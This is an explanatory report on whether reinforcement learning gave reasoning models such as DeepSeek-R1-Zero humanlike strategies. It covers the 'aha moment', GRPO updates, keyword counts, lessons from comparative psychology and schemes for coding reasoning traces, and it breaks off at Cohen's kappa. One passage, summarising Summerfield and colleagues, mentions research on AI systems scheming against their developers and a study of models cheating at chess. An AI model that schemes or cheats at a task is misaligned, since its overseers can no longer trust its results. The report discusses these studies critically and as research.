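# What evidence would show that reinforcement learning produced humanlike reasoning strategies in language models

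## The claim and the training behind it

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working at length before they answer a question. Much of that working reads like a person talking through a problem. The model writes "wait" or "let me check", goes back over a step, or gives up on one approach and tries another. Since early 2025, many researchers have described these habits as humanlike strategies and credited them to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts problems and a program scores the attempts. The text between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace, whether or not it records the computation that led to the answer.

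The best-known example comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025. The task was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. An intermediate version of the model squared both sides, isolated the inner root, squared again and got x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. A little later it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then proposed re-evaluating the problem step by step and went back to the original equation.

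DeepSeek printed only part of this trace. In the lines after the announcement, the model squares both sides, isolates the root and considers squaring again, repeating its earlier moves. The fourth-degree equation factors into (x² − x − a)(x² + x + 1 − a), and spotting that would have been a step forward. The excerpt ends before any such step or any answer, so readers can't tell from it whether the model had discovered anything.

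### What DeepSeek reported

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the preprint that introduced the model, presented the passage as a sign that a model given only the right incentives "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". It said that during this phase the model learns to give a problem more thinking time by "reevaluating its initial approach", and that reflection and the search for alternative approaches "arise spontaneously". In support, it reported that accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and that the traces grew from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands. Its discussion of the aha moment included no count of reflective words.

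In September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) added word counts in the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and tied the aha moment to "a sudden increase in the use of the word 'wait'". For the supplement to the Nature paper, three experts each thought of some reflective words and merged them into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The total count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000 of the 10,400-step run.

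These are total counts, and the traces were getting longer the whole time. If answers grow tenfold while the listed words grow sevenfold, the words have become rarer per thousand tokens. The list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in ordinary mathematical arguments. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and Guo and colleagues report that this made both length and performance jump. The spikes in "wait" fall in the same stretch of training, and the published counts don't separate them from the effect of the longer limit.

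The sudden increase was also limited to one word. DeepSeek reports that the ten words together became more common gradually. *Logic-RL* (2025), a smaller replication, also found that words like "check" and "verify" became steadily more common, with no jump. Its model never wrote the "aha" sentence, and it was already reflecting and verifying in some form by step 10.

### Where a model's habits can come from

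A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Every kind of training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, making some continuations more likely and others less likely.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token of existing documents. DeepSeek's model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which has not yet had any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A base model can continue a text in the style of its training documents, including worked solutions in which someone notices a mistake. Many developers finish pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller selection of documents, often rich in mathematics, code or reasoning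 traces.

Fine-tuning on traces is a narrower form of imitation. Developers train the model on solved problems with long traces, often written by another model, and it learns the phrasing along with the method. DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-R1, the model it built for the public after R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational style, and a language model rewrote more of them to match. The finished examples were in the first person. In the supplement, DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and don't indicate that the model has acquired humanlike intelligence. R1's chatty phrases, such as "Hmm, okay", reflect a style DeepSeek chose. The scientific claim relies on R1-Zero because that model never went through this stage.

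In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model has no examples to copy. It writes its own attempts, and an automatic check decides whether the final answer is correct. This replaces the older method's human rankings of answers and the second model that learns to predict them, as Raschka explains in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. Applying the procedure directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on traces, is called zero-RL. Zero-RL removes those traces as a source of humanlike phrasing, but such phrasing can still come from pretraining. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) documents that DeepSeek's base model already writes "Aha" and "wait" on some mathematics problems.

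Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, measured how often OLMo-3, a model whose developers released its intermediate versions, wrote the word "wait" at each of these stages. After the main stage of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote it 0.04 times per thousand tokens. After mid-training, on data that included reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03. It was 4.94 in the finished base model and about 12.7 after zero-RL. The word had therefore become common during mid-training, before reinforcement learning raised its rate about two and a half times. Someone who compared only the last two figures would miss the earlier increase and might well conclude that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use the word.

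### One update, step by step

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its core is simple enough to work by hand.

1. The model receives a question and writes a group of answers to it, each with its own trace. DeepSeek drew sixteen per question. Eight will do here.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight are correct, so that the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.
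3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how the answer did relative to its group: A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.
4. The program adjusts the parameters so as to make the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those advantages.

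Two constraints keep each update small. One limits how much the update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and the other penalises the model for diverging from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run. Each step covered 32 questions and 512 answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. If only one of eight answers is correct, it gets about +2.65, but if seven are correct, each gets +0.38. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often. *SRPO* (2025) reports that nearly half the groups in a later training run by the Kwaipilot team at the Chinese company Kuaishou had identical rewards, typically because the model always solved the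 easier problems.

DeepSeek added another reward, of equal weight, for putting the reasoning between required tags. If all eight answers comply, this reward raises every score by the same amount and cancels out when the program subtracts the mean. The prompt asked for a reasoning process followed by an answer. It described an assistant that first thinks "in the mind", which already puts the process in human terms, but the researchers deliberately left out any instruction to reflect or to use a particular strategy.

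The reward depends only on the final answer and the format, and all the tokens in an answer share one advantage. If one of the two correct answers contains "wait, let me check" followed by a restatement of a line that was already fine, those tokens get +1.73 like the rest of the answer. If one of the six wrong answers contains a check that caught a real slip before the model made a different mistake later, that check gets −0.58. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) makes the general point that a single outcome reward doesn't identify which decision mattered.

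Over thousands of questions such accidents partly average out, and a phrase tends to become more common if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones to the same question. The phrase may help the model answer correctly, or it may just occur alongside something else that helps, such as a longer trace. A rise in "wait" during training is therefore some evidence that the word is correlated with right answers, and much weaker evidence that it helps produce them.

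### How the wording spread

According to Liu, Chen and colleagues, several small projects reproduced R1-Zero's training on models of one to seven billion parameters within days of its release, and all of them reported an aha moment. The same researchers went on to examine the effect more sceptically. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) includes a table of replications with a "Yes" or "No" row for the aha moment.

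Technical reports made the comparison with people explicit. The Kwaipilot team saw reflection and backtracking become more frequent in its own training run and wrote of "the emergence of 'reflection' analogous to human cognitive processes". It measured this with a keyword search, counting a response as an "aha response" if it contained any phrase from a list that included "but" and "maybe". *PersRM-R1* (2025), about training a model to judge which of two replies better suits a particular user, calls verification, backtracking and two other behaviours "human-like reasoning skills" that the starting model did not show on this task. It likens their appearance to R1's aha moment. Its evidence is a box of sample sentences and a comparison with fine-tuning alone.

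By June 2026, *CHERRY* (2026) was describing the same reported moment as a "meta-cognitive state transition" that developers could produce by training on a few well-chosen tokens. A textbook from November, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), still reproduces the original passage as a particularly intriguing observation. By contrast, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), called the evidence for such episodes anecdotal before setting out to measure them.

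DeepSeek's own position was more mixed than this history suggests. The caption under the famous passage mentions an "anthropomorphic tone", but Guo and colleagues wrote that they skipped human examples partly because imitation prevents a model from finding "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". The firm claim that what emerged resembles human cognition came largely from other people.

### Four premises

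The claim that reinforcement learning produced humanlike reasoning strategies runs several assertions together. Let B be some behaviour, such as checking a step or abandoning an approach that isn't working. The claim then needs four premises:

1. The trace shows B.
2. B does work, in the sense that the model's answers depend on it.
3. Reinforcement learning produced B.
4. B is humanlike: it resembles what people do when they solve such problems.

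A reasoning trace can include checking that doesn't affect the answer. The model writes "let me verify", restates the line above, and gives the same answer it would have given without the check. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes generating reflective tokens from reflection that changes what the model does next, and some researchers object more broadly to reading traces as thoughts. DeepSeek's accuracy gains don't establish that reflection changed the model's answers, because accuracy and reflective words rose together in a single run and either could have risen without the other.

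A model's checking can also catch real errors without being a result of reinforcement learning, if the base model already caught its errors in the same way and about as often. Training may instead have made an existing habit more frequent, which is a real effect but a smaller one than creating the habit.

Reinforcement learning could also produce a check that works but has little in common with what people do. Kou and colleagues quote a solution from OLMo-3 after zero-RL that contains the word "wait" 36 times, once to point out that 2 is 2/1. Such repetition might help the model, but it would still be hard to match with how anyone solves a problem.

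## What "humanlike" and "strategy" mean

Whether 36 uses of "wait" resemble anything a person does depends on what we compare. A person's rough working might contain the same word, the same kind of check, or the same mistakes in the same places, and each match would be a different finding. "Strategy" needs defining first, because we have to know whether a behaviour is a strategy before we can ask whether it is a humanlike one.

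### A procedure chosen for the problem

Psychologists who study arithmetic have long disagreed about what "strategy" means. Ostad (1997), in *Strategic Competence*, reviews their definitions, including Robert Siegler and Eric Jenkins's definition of a strategy as "any procedure that is nonobligatory and goal directed". Shifting a car from first gear to second isn't a strategy in this sense, because only one procedure will achieve the driver's goal. A child working out 4 + 3 can count on fingers, count up from four or remember the answer. Each of these, including remembering, is a strategy as long as other methods could have reached the same goal.

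*Reactive and Proactive Control in Arithmetical Strategy Selection* (Tiberghien, Notebaert and colleagues, 2018) uses a looser definition, which covers any "procedure or set of procedures to accomplish a high-level goal". By that standard, almost everything a language model writes on the way to an answer would qualify, and the claim about reinforcement learning would be true but uninformative. In this report, a strategy is a procedure that a solver selects, depending on the problem, from several that could serve the same goal. Some psychologists also require that a strategy be open to conscious control, but this report leaves that out because the definition works without it and nobody knows how to check it in a language model.

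Experiments can measure how people select strategies. Tiberghien and colleagues showed 45 students a grid of 49 squares and asked how many were green. Counting the green squares is quickest when there are few of them, but when 44 are green it is quicker to count the five empty squares and subtract. The students pointed at the squares as they counted, which showed the experimenter which method they were using. They chose freely in one condition and had to use a single method throughout in each of the other two, which showed how fast and accurate each student was with each method. The researchers could then see where a student switched methods and whether that was a good place to switch. Correct answers alone would not show selection, because a student who counts green squares on every grid can get every answer right.

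A single attempt reveals little about how someone chooses between strategies. Siegler and Campbell point out that the same child often uses one strategy and then a different one a few minutes later.

A check counts as a strategy if the model uses it selectively, on problems that call for it. The equation from R1-Zero's famous trace, √(a − √(a + x)) = x, is one such problem. With a = 3, squaring twice gives a fourth-degree equation with four real roots: 1, −2 and roughly 2.30 and −1.30. Only x = 1 satisfies the original equation, because squaring introduced the other three, so each root needs to be substituted back. Solving 3x + 5 = 11 takes only reversible steps and carries no such risk. A model that usually substitutes back after squaring, but usually doesn't on the easy equation, is using the check as a strategy. If it substitutes back on every problem, the check is a habit, though perhaps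 a useful one. A model might also write "let me check" and substitute nothing, in which case it hasn't checked at all. Accuracy could rise in any of these cases, so a rise doesn't show which one occurred.

### Problem solving as search

The usual terms for describing a solver's choices come from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs in the 1950s and compared them with transcripts of people thinking aloud. In their account, a problem space consists of the situations a solver could reach, including the start and the goal, and the moves that turn one situation into another. To solve the problem, the solver searches for a path from start to goal. Trying every sequence of moves soon becomes impractical, since ten possible moves at each of six steps make a million sequences. Solvers therefore rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which move to try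 next.

Newell and Simon gave particular attention to one heuristic, means-ends analysis. The solver compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference and looks for a move that reduces it. If something blocks that move, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal. In the equation above, x is under two roots. Squaring removes the outer one and leaves 3 − √(3 + x) = x². Squaring again immediately wouldn't help, because the left side would expand to 12 + x − 6√(3 + x), which still contains a root. So the solver adopts the subgoal of getting the root alone on one side before squaring again.

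R1-Zero's trace follows exactly this path before the "aha" sentence. Many textbook solutions follow it too, so the order of the steps can't show whether the model searched for the path or reproduced a familiar one.

The account does let us check reflective language against what a model does. Backtracking means returning to an earlier situation and making a different move, so if "wait" marks backtracking, the model should do both in the text that follows. R1-Zero returned to the original equation but then repeated its earlier moves.

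Search alone is too broad to count as a humanlike trait, because Newell and Simon meant their account of it to cover computers as well as people. Any likeness to people has to be in which moves the solver considers, in what order, and when it abandons them.

### Five grades of likeness

The neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the problem and what steps it takes. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) uses these levels to argue that a model can match people at the computational level, by solving the same task, while relying on a different algorithm.

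Marr's levels are too coarse for judging reasoning traces, because most of the evidence falls between them. The table divides similarity to human reasoning into finer levels, using answer checking as the example.

| Likeness in | What it predicts beyond the row above | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model writes "let me check" where a person might | None, since it concerns only the text |
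| Function | If someone plants an error in the working, the check catches it and the answer changes | Computational |
| Choices and errors | The model checks the kinds of problem that people check, and misses the slips that people miss | Between computational and algorithmic |
| Algorithm | The match holds on new problems designed to separate this procedure from its rivals, and altering an intermediate result causes the error that the procedure implies | Algorithmic |
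| Mechanism | Whatever disturbs the physical process in people, such as fatigue, has a counterpart in the model | Implementational |

Wording is the odd one out. A model can share any of the other features with people without sharing their phrases.

A classic study of addition, which Ostad describes, shows how much the choices-and-errors row can add. Guy Groen and John Parkman considered three ways a child might add by counting: count out both numbers from zero, start from the first number and count up by the second, or start from the larger number and count up by the smaller. For 3 + 6, all three give 9, so they are identical in function, but they take nine, six and three steps respectively. If each step takes time, the methods predict different response times. The smaller number best predicted first-graders' times, so Groen and Parkman concluded that the children were starting from the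 larger number.

The same study shows why a matching pattern can mislead. Adults' average times seemed to fit the same rule, as though they too were counting up, only much faster. But Groen and Parkman concluded that adults remembered about 95% of the answers and counted for the rest, so the averages came mostly from recall.

A person's response time has no obvious equivalent in a language model, so researchers have to assume one, such as the length of the reasoning trace. Shah and colleagues call this assumption a linking hypothesis and warn that a close fit between model and human data under one hypothesis may disappear under another.

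Errors are especially informative because many different procedures lead to right answers. The comparative psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend "signature testing", in which researchers look for a characteristic pattern of errors, limits and biases as well as checking whether an animal passes a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* presents this as a way to narrow down the explanations for an animal's behaviour.

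A "humanlike reasoning strategy" must resemble human reasoning at least in the choices and errors it produces; otherwise, the term means only a useful habit expressed in familiar words. Similarity in algorithm would support a much stronger claim. Requiring similarity in mechanism is too strict because, as *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) observes, defining a capacity by its physical implementation rules out language models before any evidence is considered.

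### Some hard cases

A conventional chess engine follows a line of play, finds that it loses a piece, returns to the earlier position and tries another move. This is backtracking in Newell and Simon's sense, and it serves the same purpose as a player abandoning a line. But programmers built backtracking into the search, and the engine does it in every position, so it is closer to a required step than to a chosen strategy. An engine's rules for skipping unpromising moves have a better claim to being strategies, since what they skip depends on the position. Engines also search differently from people. Newell and Simon remarked in the 1970s that chess programs sometimes examined a million branches or more, whereas the strongest players seldom explored more than a hundred.

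Even a person can say "wait" without checking anything, as when a student recites a memorised proof in which one line begins with that word. Under Siegler and Jenkins's definition, recalling a proof when one could have derived it does count as a strategy, but the hesitation is still just part of the recalled text. A teacher could find out what the student was doing by changing an assumption so that a later line no longer follows. A student who was checking would stop at that line, while one who was reciting would carry on. The same doubt arises with a model whose training documents include worked solutions, and it can be tested in the same way.

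A model might also check its work without writing anything about it. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal computation many times before it produces a word. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of computation the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", without ever writing "wait". This may have been an unfinished computation running to its end rather than a check. Either way, a researcher who looks for reflection by counting words would miss it.

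Finally, suppose a system proves an open theorem by a route no person would take, perhaps through ten thousand cases that nobody can summarise. The proof is as good as any other. If the system chose its methods with great skill, it has strategies, but they aren't humanlike.

How well a model performs is therefore a separate question from whether it reasons as people do. A model that made a seven-year-old's counting mistakes would resemble people more but score worse. R1-Zero's gains on the AIME are no evidence either way about whether it came to reason as people do.

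### What comparative psychology learned

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had seen the dog lift the latch by accident and then learn the movement over many attempts, but a visitor who hadn't seen this might well have concluded that the dog understood latches. In 1894 he published the rule that psychologists now call Morgan's canon. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a rule against crediting an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one is enough to explain it.

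Reinforcement learning can reward steps that didn't help, as happened with the dog. A finished performance can look the same whether the learner understood the task or stumbled on something that worked. But trial and error can also produce a flexible procedure, not just a trick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a number of researchers now doubt that associative learning and complex cognition are mutually exclusive.

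Morgan's canon has many critics. It isn't clear what makes one faculty "lower" than another, and if "lower" means simpler, there are several kinds of simplicity. For example, crediting chimpanzees with humanlike causal learning adds a process to the chimpanzee mind, but it may be the simpler account of evolution, because humans and chimpanzees are closely related and could have inherited the ability from a common ancestor. Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argue that sceptics must justify treating the absence of a mental capacity as the default. Fitzpatrick acknowledges in *Against Morgan's Canon* that the principle still significantly influences discussions of animal minds.

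The canon is easier to defend as a rule for particular cases. If researchers already know that a species learns by association, they should rule out that explanation before inferring something more elaborate. This version applies well to language models because some base models already write "wait" and "aha", which gives independent support to copied phrasing as a rival explanation. But it would be a mistake to prefer imitation alone as the explanation whatever the results. If a model caught planted errors on thousands of unfamiliar problems, the imitation account would need an enormous stock of fitting examples, so it would no longer be the simple one.

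*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) uses attempts to teach language to apes as a warning about attributing humanlike abilities. It is addressed to researchers who study whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised from the 1960s, learned to use 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". People took this as a compound she had invented, though she might equally have signed "water" and then "bird" because both were in front of her. Nobody had worked out how often such apt pairs would occur by chance.

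Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had begun as an enthusiast, filmed his chimpanzee Nim with the trainers and analysed their interactions statistically. The videos showed the trainers unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Terrace also considered that the apes might be making signs more or less at random until they got food or tickling, a more mundane explanation that earlier researchers had neglected. Nim's best-known long "sentence" had 16 signs, nearly all of them repetitions of "give", "orange", "me" and "eat".

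Like "water bird", R1-Zero's "aha" sentence is a striking example without a rate of occurrence or a baseline. Nim's string of 16 signs is similar to a trace that contains "wait" 36 times, since in both cases the learner may be repeating something that has tended to come before a reward. Experiments are needed to show whether the repetition does anything more.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar flaws in studies of scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory and overstated results. One study of whether models cheat at chess counted unexpected moves as hacks, although an unexpected move may simply be a bad one. The analogy with apes has limits. Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI systems have mastered natural language, which the apes never did. Traces are also far easier to study than Nim was, because researchers can sample thousands from the same model,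 alter them halfway and compare them with traces from before training. As with the ape studies, researchers still need to say in advance which more mundane explanation would account for the same behaviour.

### The opposite error

Researchers can also be too cautious about calling behaviour humanlike. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for the refusal to recognise humanlike qualities in animals that have them. He accepted that researchers shouldn't credit a species with abilities without evidence, but argued that "charges of anthropomorphism are meaningless without a precise critique of the hypotheses". Similarly, someone who dismisses a model's checking as "just text" should explain just as precisely what else would produce the behaviour.

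A fair comparison between models and people needs records of how people actually reason. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals against an inflated picture of human thought. People recite proofs, check their work half-heartedly and repeat failed approaches, so a model that does the same may fall short of ideal reasoning and still be quite humanlike.

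Millière and Rathkopf identify two such biases in research on language models. The first is to treat a failed test as proof that the model lacks the ability, when something incidental may have caused the failure. In one study, people outperformed models on complicated nested sentences, but the people had received training and feedback, while the models had seen no examples. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

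This bias can also distort claims about training. Suppose a base model can check its work but doesn't when given only a question. A researcher who concludes that it can't will credit reinforcement learning with creating the ability, when training may only have made the model use it without being prompted.

The second bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's capacity because its method isn't the human one. They compare a model that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition unlike any that people use. The second model is competent at addition despite its strange method, but the first isn't, because it can't handle a new sum. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) raises a related worry that researchers designing models often assume reasoning has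 to take place in natural language.

Millière and Rathkopf's argument defends models' competence, but it doesn't support the claim that their strategies are humanlike. The strange method of addition counts as real addition even though people don't add that way.

Researchers don't all have to be equally wary of both errors. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that comparative psychology gains from competition between people with opposite biases, so individuals may as well follow their hunches. That seems right as long as both camps accept the same tests. An optimist and a sceptic can disagree about what a model is doing when it writes "let me check" and still agree to plant an error in its working and see whether the model finds it.

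## Coding reasoning traces with schemes from psychology

To test whether a model's checks work, researchers first have to find them by labelling what each part of a reasoning trace does. Two readers of the same trace won't always choose the same labels. Psychologists face this problem with think-aloud protocols, which are transcripts of people saying their thoughts while they solve a problem. They label the transcripts with a coding scheme, a set of defined categories and rules for applying them. Researchers now apply such schemes to reasoning traces, often using a language model, known as an LLM judge, to do most of the labelling.

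### When thinking aloud counts as data

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report the thoughts they are attending to, since these are already in short-term memory. Reports are therefore most reliable when people talk as they work, or immediately afterwards, and just say what comes to mind. Asking them to explain their steps is riskier because they have to think of reasons they wouldn't otherwise have considered, and this can change how they solve the problem. Even a good report has gaps. For example, someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can say the answer but not how it came to mind.

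Researchers can check whether talking interferes with problem solving by giving the same problems to people who work in silence. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 such studies in 2011. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, but asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved it.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had already collected evidence against self-reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an onlooker would, by guessing a plausible cause.

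These findings are compatible with Ericsson and Simon's, because the shoppers had to name a cause rather than report a thought they were having. People can report their steps accurately and still be wrong about why they took them. If someone solving an equation says, "I'll try factoring, because it looks symmetrical," the statement that they'll try factoring is better evidence than the reason they give for it.

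Some of these conditions have counterparts in language models. The model writes its trace before its answer, so the record is made during the work. DeepSeek asked R1-Zero for a reasoning process but not for a justification of each step. Traces can have gaps too, since a model can compute something without writing it down.

The condition about attention is harder to transfer to models. Ericsson and Simon had a theory of the memory store that people's words come from, supported by decades of memory experiments. There is no equally well-supported account of which internal states, if any, a model's words reflect. Comparing thinking aloud with working silently also doesn't work for models. Talking leaves a person's problem solving roughly as it was, but a model takes its own trace as input for every new token, so removing the trace changes the process under study. This makes a trace more like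 written working than like speech. There is also no human equivalent of the training, which runs through thousands of attempts and reinforces whichever phrases happened to precede right answers.

### One trace under four schemes

Suppose a model has to buy exactly 44 pens, which come in packs of 6 and packs of 10. The table shows a short invented trace and how four schemes would probably label it.

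| Sentence | Keyword count | Four behaviours | Schoenfeld's episodes | Bloom's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I need exactly 44 pens, but they come in packs of 6 and packs of 10. | "but" | None | Read | Remember |
| 2. I'll start with as many tens as possible. | None | None | Plan | Apply (one step with sentence 3) |
| 3. Four tens make 40, which leaves 4. | None | None | Implement | Apply |
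| 4. No number of sixes makes 4, so that won't work. | None | Verification, backtracking | Verify | Evaluate |
| 5. Wait, whatever the tens leave has to be a multiple of 6. | "wait" | Backward chaining | Analyse | Analyse |
| 6. Two tens leave 24, which is four sixes. | None | None | Implement | Apply |
| 7. 20 + 24 = 44, as required. | None | Verification | Verify | Evaluate |

The keyword column counts matches to DeepSeek's list of ten reflective words. It has two matches, one of them an ordinary "but", and misses both of the real checks. The list's compilers drew on their own suggestions, not on a study of how people use these words when they reason. Even "wait" is an unreliable sign of reflection. Kou and colleagues asked a panel of experts to read uses of the word that OLMo-3 produced before and after mid-training, and the panel judged 2 of 27 reflective before and only 15 of 27 after.

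A model can also keep a behaviour after it stops writing the words that signal it. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that learned an arithmetic puzzle through reinforcement learning. At first it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it reached the target, without such remarks. A keyword count would suggest that the model had stopped checking, although it was still rejecting combinations that missed the target.

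Gandhi and colleagues' own scheme covers four behaviours. Verification is checking a result, and backtracking is abandoning an approach after finding it fails. Subgoal setting is breaking a problem into smaller steps, and backward chaining is starting from the desired result and working out what would lead to it. They used these categories to study why some models improve more than others under reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

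All four ideas have a long history in research on human problem solving, including Newell and Simon's work on search. But Gandhi and colleagues chose them because they are easy to identify and seem to match how people tackle such puzzles and mathematical proofs. Those are reasonable grounds for trying the categories, but they don't validate the scheme on people. That would require coding human transcripts and showing that the labels predict something about the solver. The paper's main text also reports no agreement figures between GPT-4o-mini and human coders. Such figures matter because some sentences fit more than one category. Sentence 5, for example, works backwards from the goal but also sets an intermediate target, so another coder could reasonably call it subgoal setting.

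The prompts that define these behaviours for the judge may not work on other kinds of trace. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, studied models that solve problems by writing and running programs. In preliminary tests, the original prompts weren't consistently reliable. One likely difficulty is that a program can check an answer without a sentence like "let's verify this", so a judge looking for such sentences would miss the check.

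Payoungkhamdee and colleagues rewrote the prompts and used a different judge. They found verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining in at least 96% of responses from Qwen3-8B, their strongest model, and backtracking in 44%. They contrast this with ordinary text, where they say backtracking is the most common of the four. Some of the contrast could come from the changes to the prompts and judge rather than from the type of trace.

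### Categories that began with people

Schoenfeld's episodes have a much firmer basis in human data. Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education, drew on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar problems. He divided their work into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. Students who knew enough mathematics often failed because they went straight from reading the problem to trying an approach, without analysing the problem first. The categories helped to explain why some attempts succeeded and others didn't, which is evidence of their validity.

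*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this scheme to DeepSeek-R1. Human annotators labelled 3,087 sentences from the model's responses to 38 questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. The researchers added a Monitor category for moments of hesitation, such as "But wait, hold on." They also labelled whole paragraphs, because one long check may include planning and calculation. A later, larger study, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-5 to label 410,991 sentences from 15 models. It dropped the paragraph labels and added an Answer category.

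These changes weaken the connection with Schoenfeld's evidence. His episodes were stretches of activity with a single purpose. They could last for minutes, and the important decisions often came between them. We can't infer from his results whether one sentence labelled Verify reflects a comparable decision.

In the SAT study, Li and colleagues also claim more similarity to people than their data support. They calculated how often each label followed every other label in R1's traces and reported "a strong alignment with human behaviors". But these frequencies come only from R1. Plan tends to precede Implement partly because the coding rules define Plan as announcing the next step and Implement as carrying out a planned strategy. A worked solution in a textbook would show much the same order.

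The fourth scheme, Bloom's taxonomy, also comes from education, where it was developed to classify what teachers want students to learn. The revised version has six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Li and colleagues considered it for their SAT study but rejected it, arguing that it misses the strategies and repeated attempts in mathematical problem solving. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) see it as a complement to Schoenfeld's scheme. For example, his Read category covers both copying out a question and working out what it means, while Bloom's levels separate the two. The study's judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, divides each trace into steps and then assigns a level to each.

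A label can suggest more than the coded text supports. The judge classed 28.4% of the steps from Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, as remembering, more than twice the share for most of the other models. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues read some of its traces and found that the model often ended by repeating its intended answer and the required format. The judge applied the coding rules correctly, because they count any restatement as remembering. But Bloom's category refers to retrieving knowledge from long-term memory, and repeating a recent line is a poor example of that.

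The choice of scheme also affects how much checking a model appears to do. In the larger Schoenfeld study, Verify accounts for about 10% of the tokens in R1's traces. In the Bloom study, evaluating accounts for 18.6% of R1's steps. The studies use different problems and units, so both figures could be right, but neither is a general measure of how often R1 checks its work.

### Agreement beyond chance

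Suppose two people read the same 100 sentences and mark those that show backtracking. Each marks 10, and they have 5 in common. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, so they agree 90% of the time. A coder who marked nothing would also agree with either of them on 90 sentences.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

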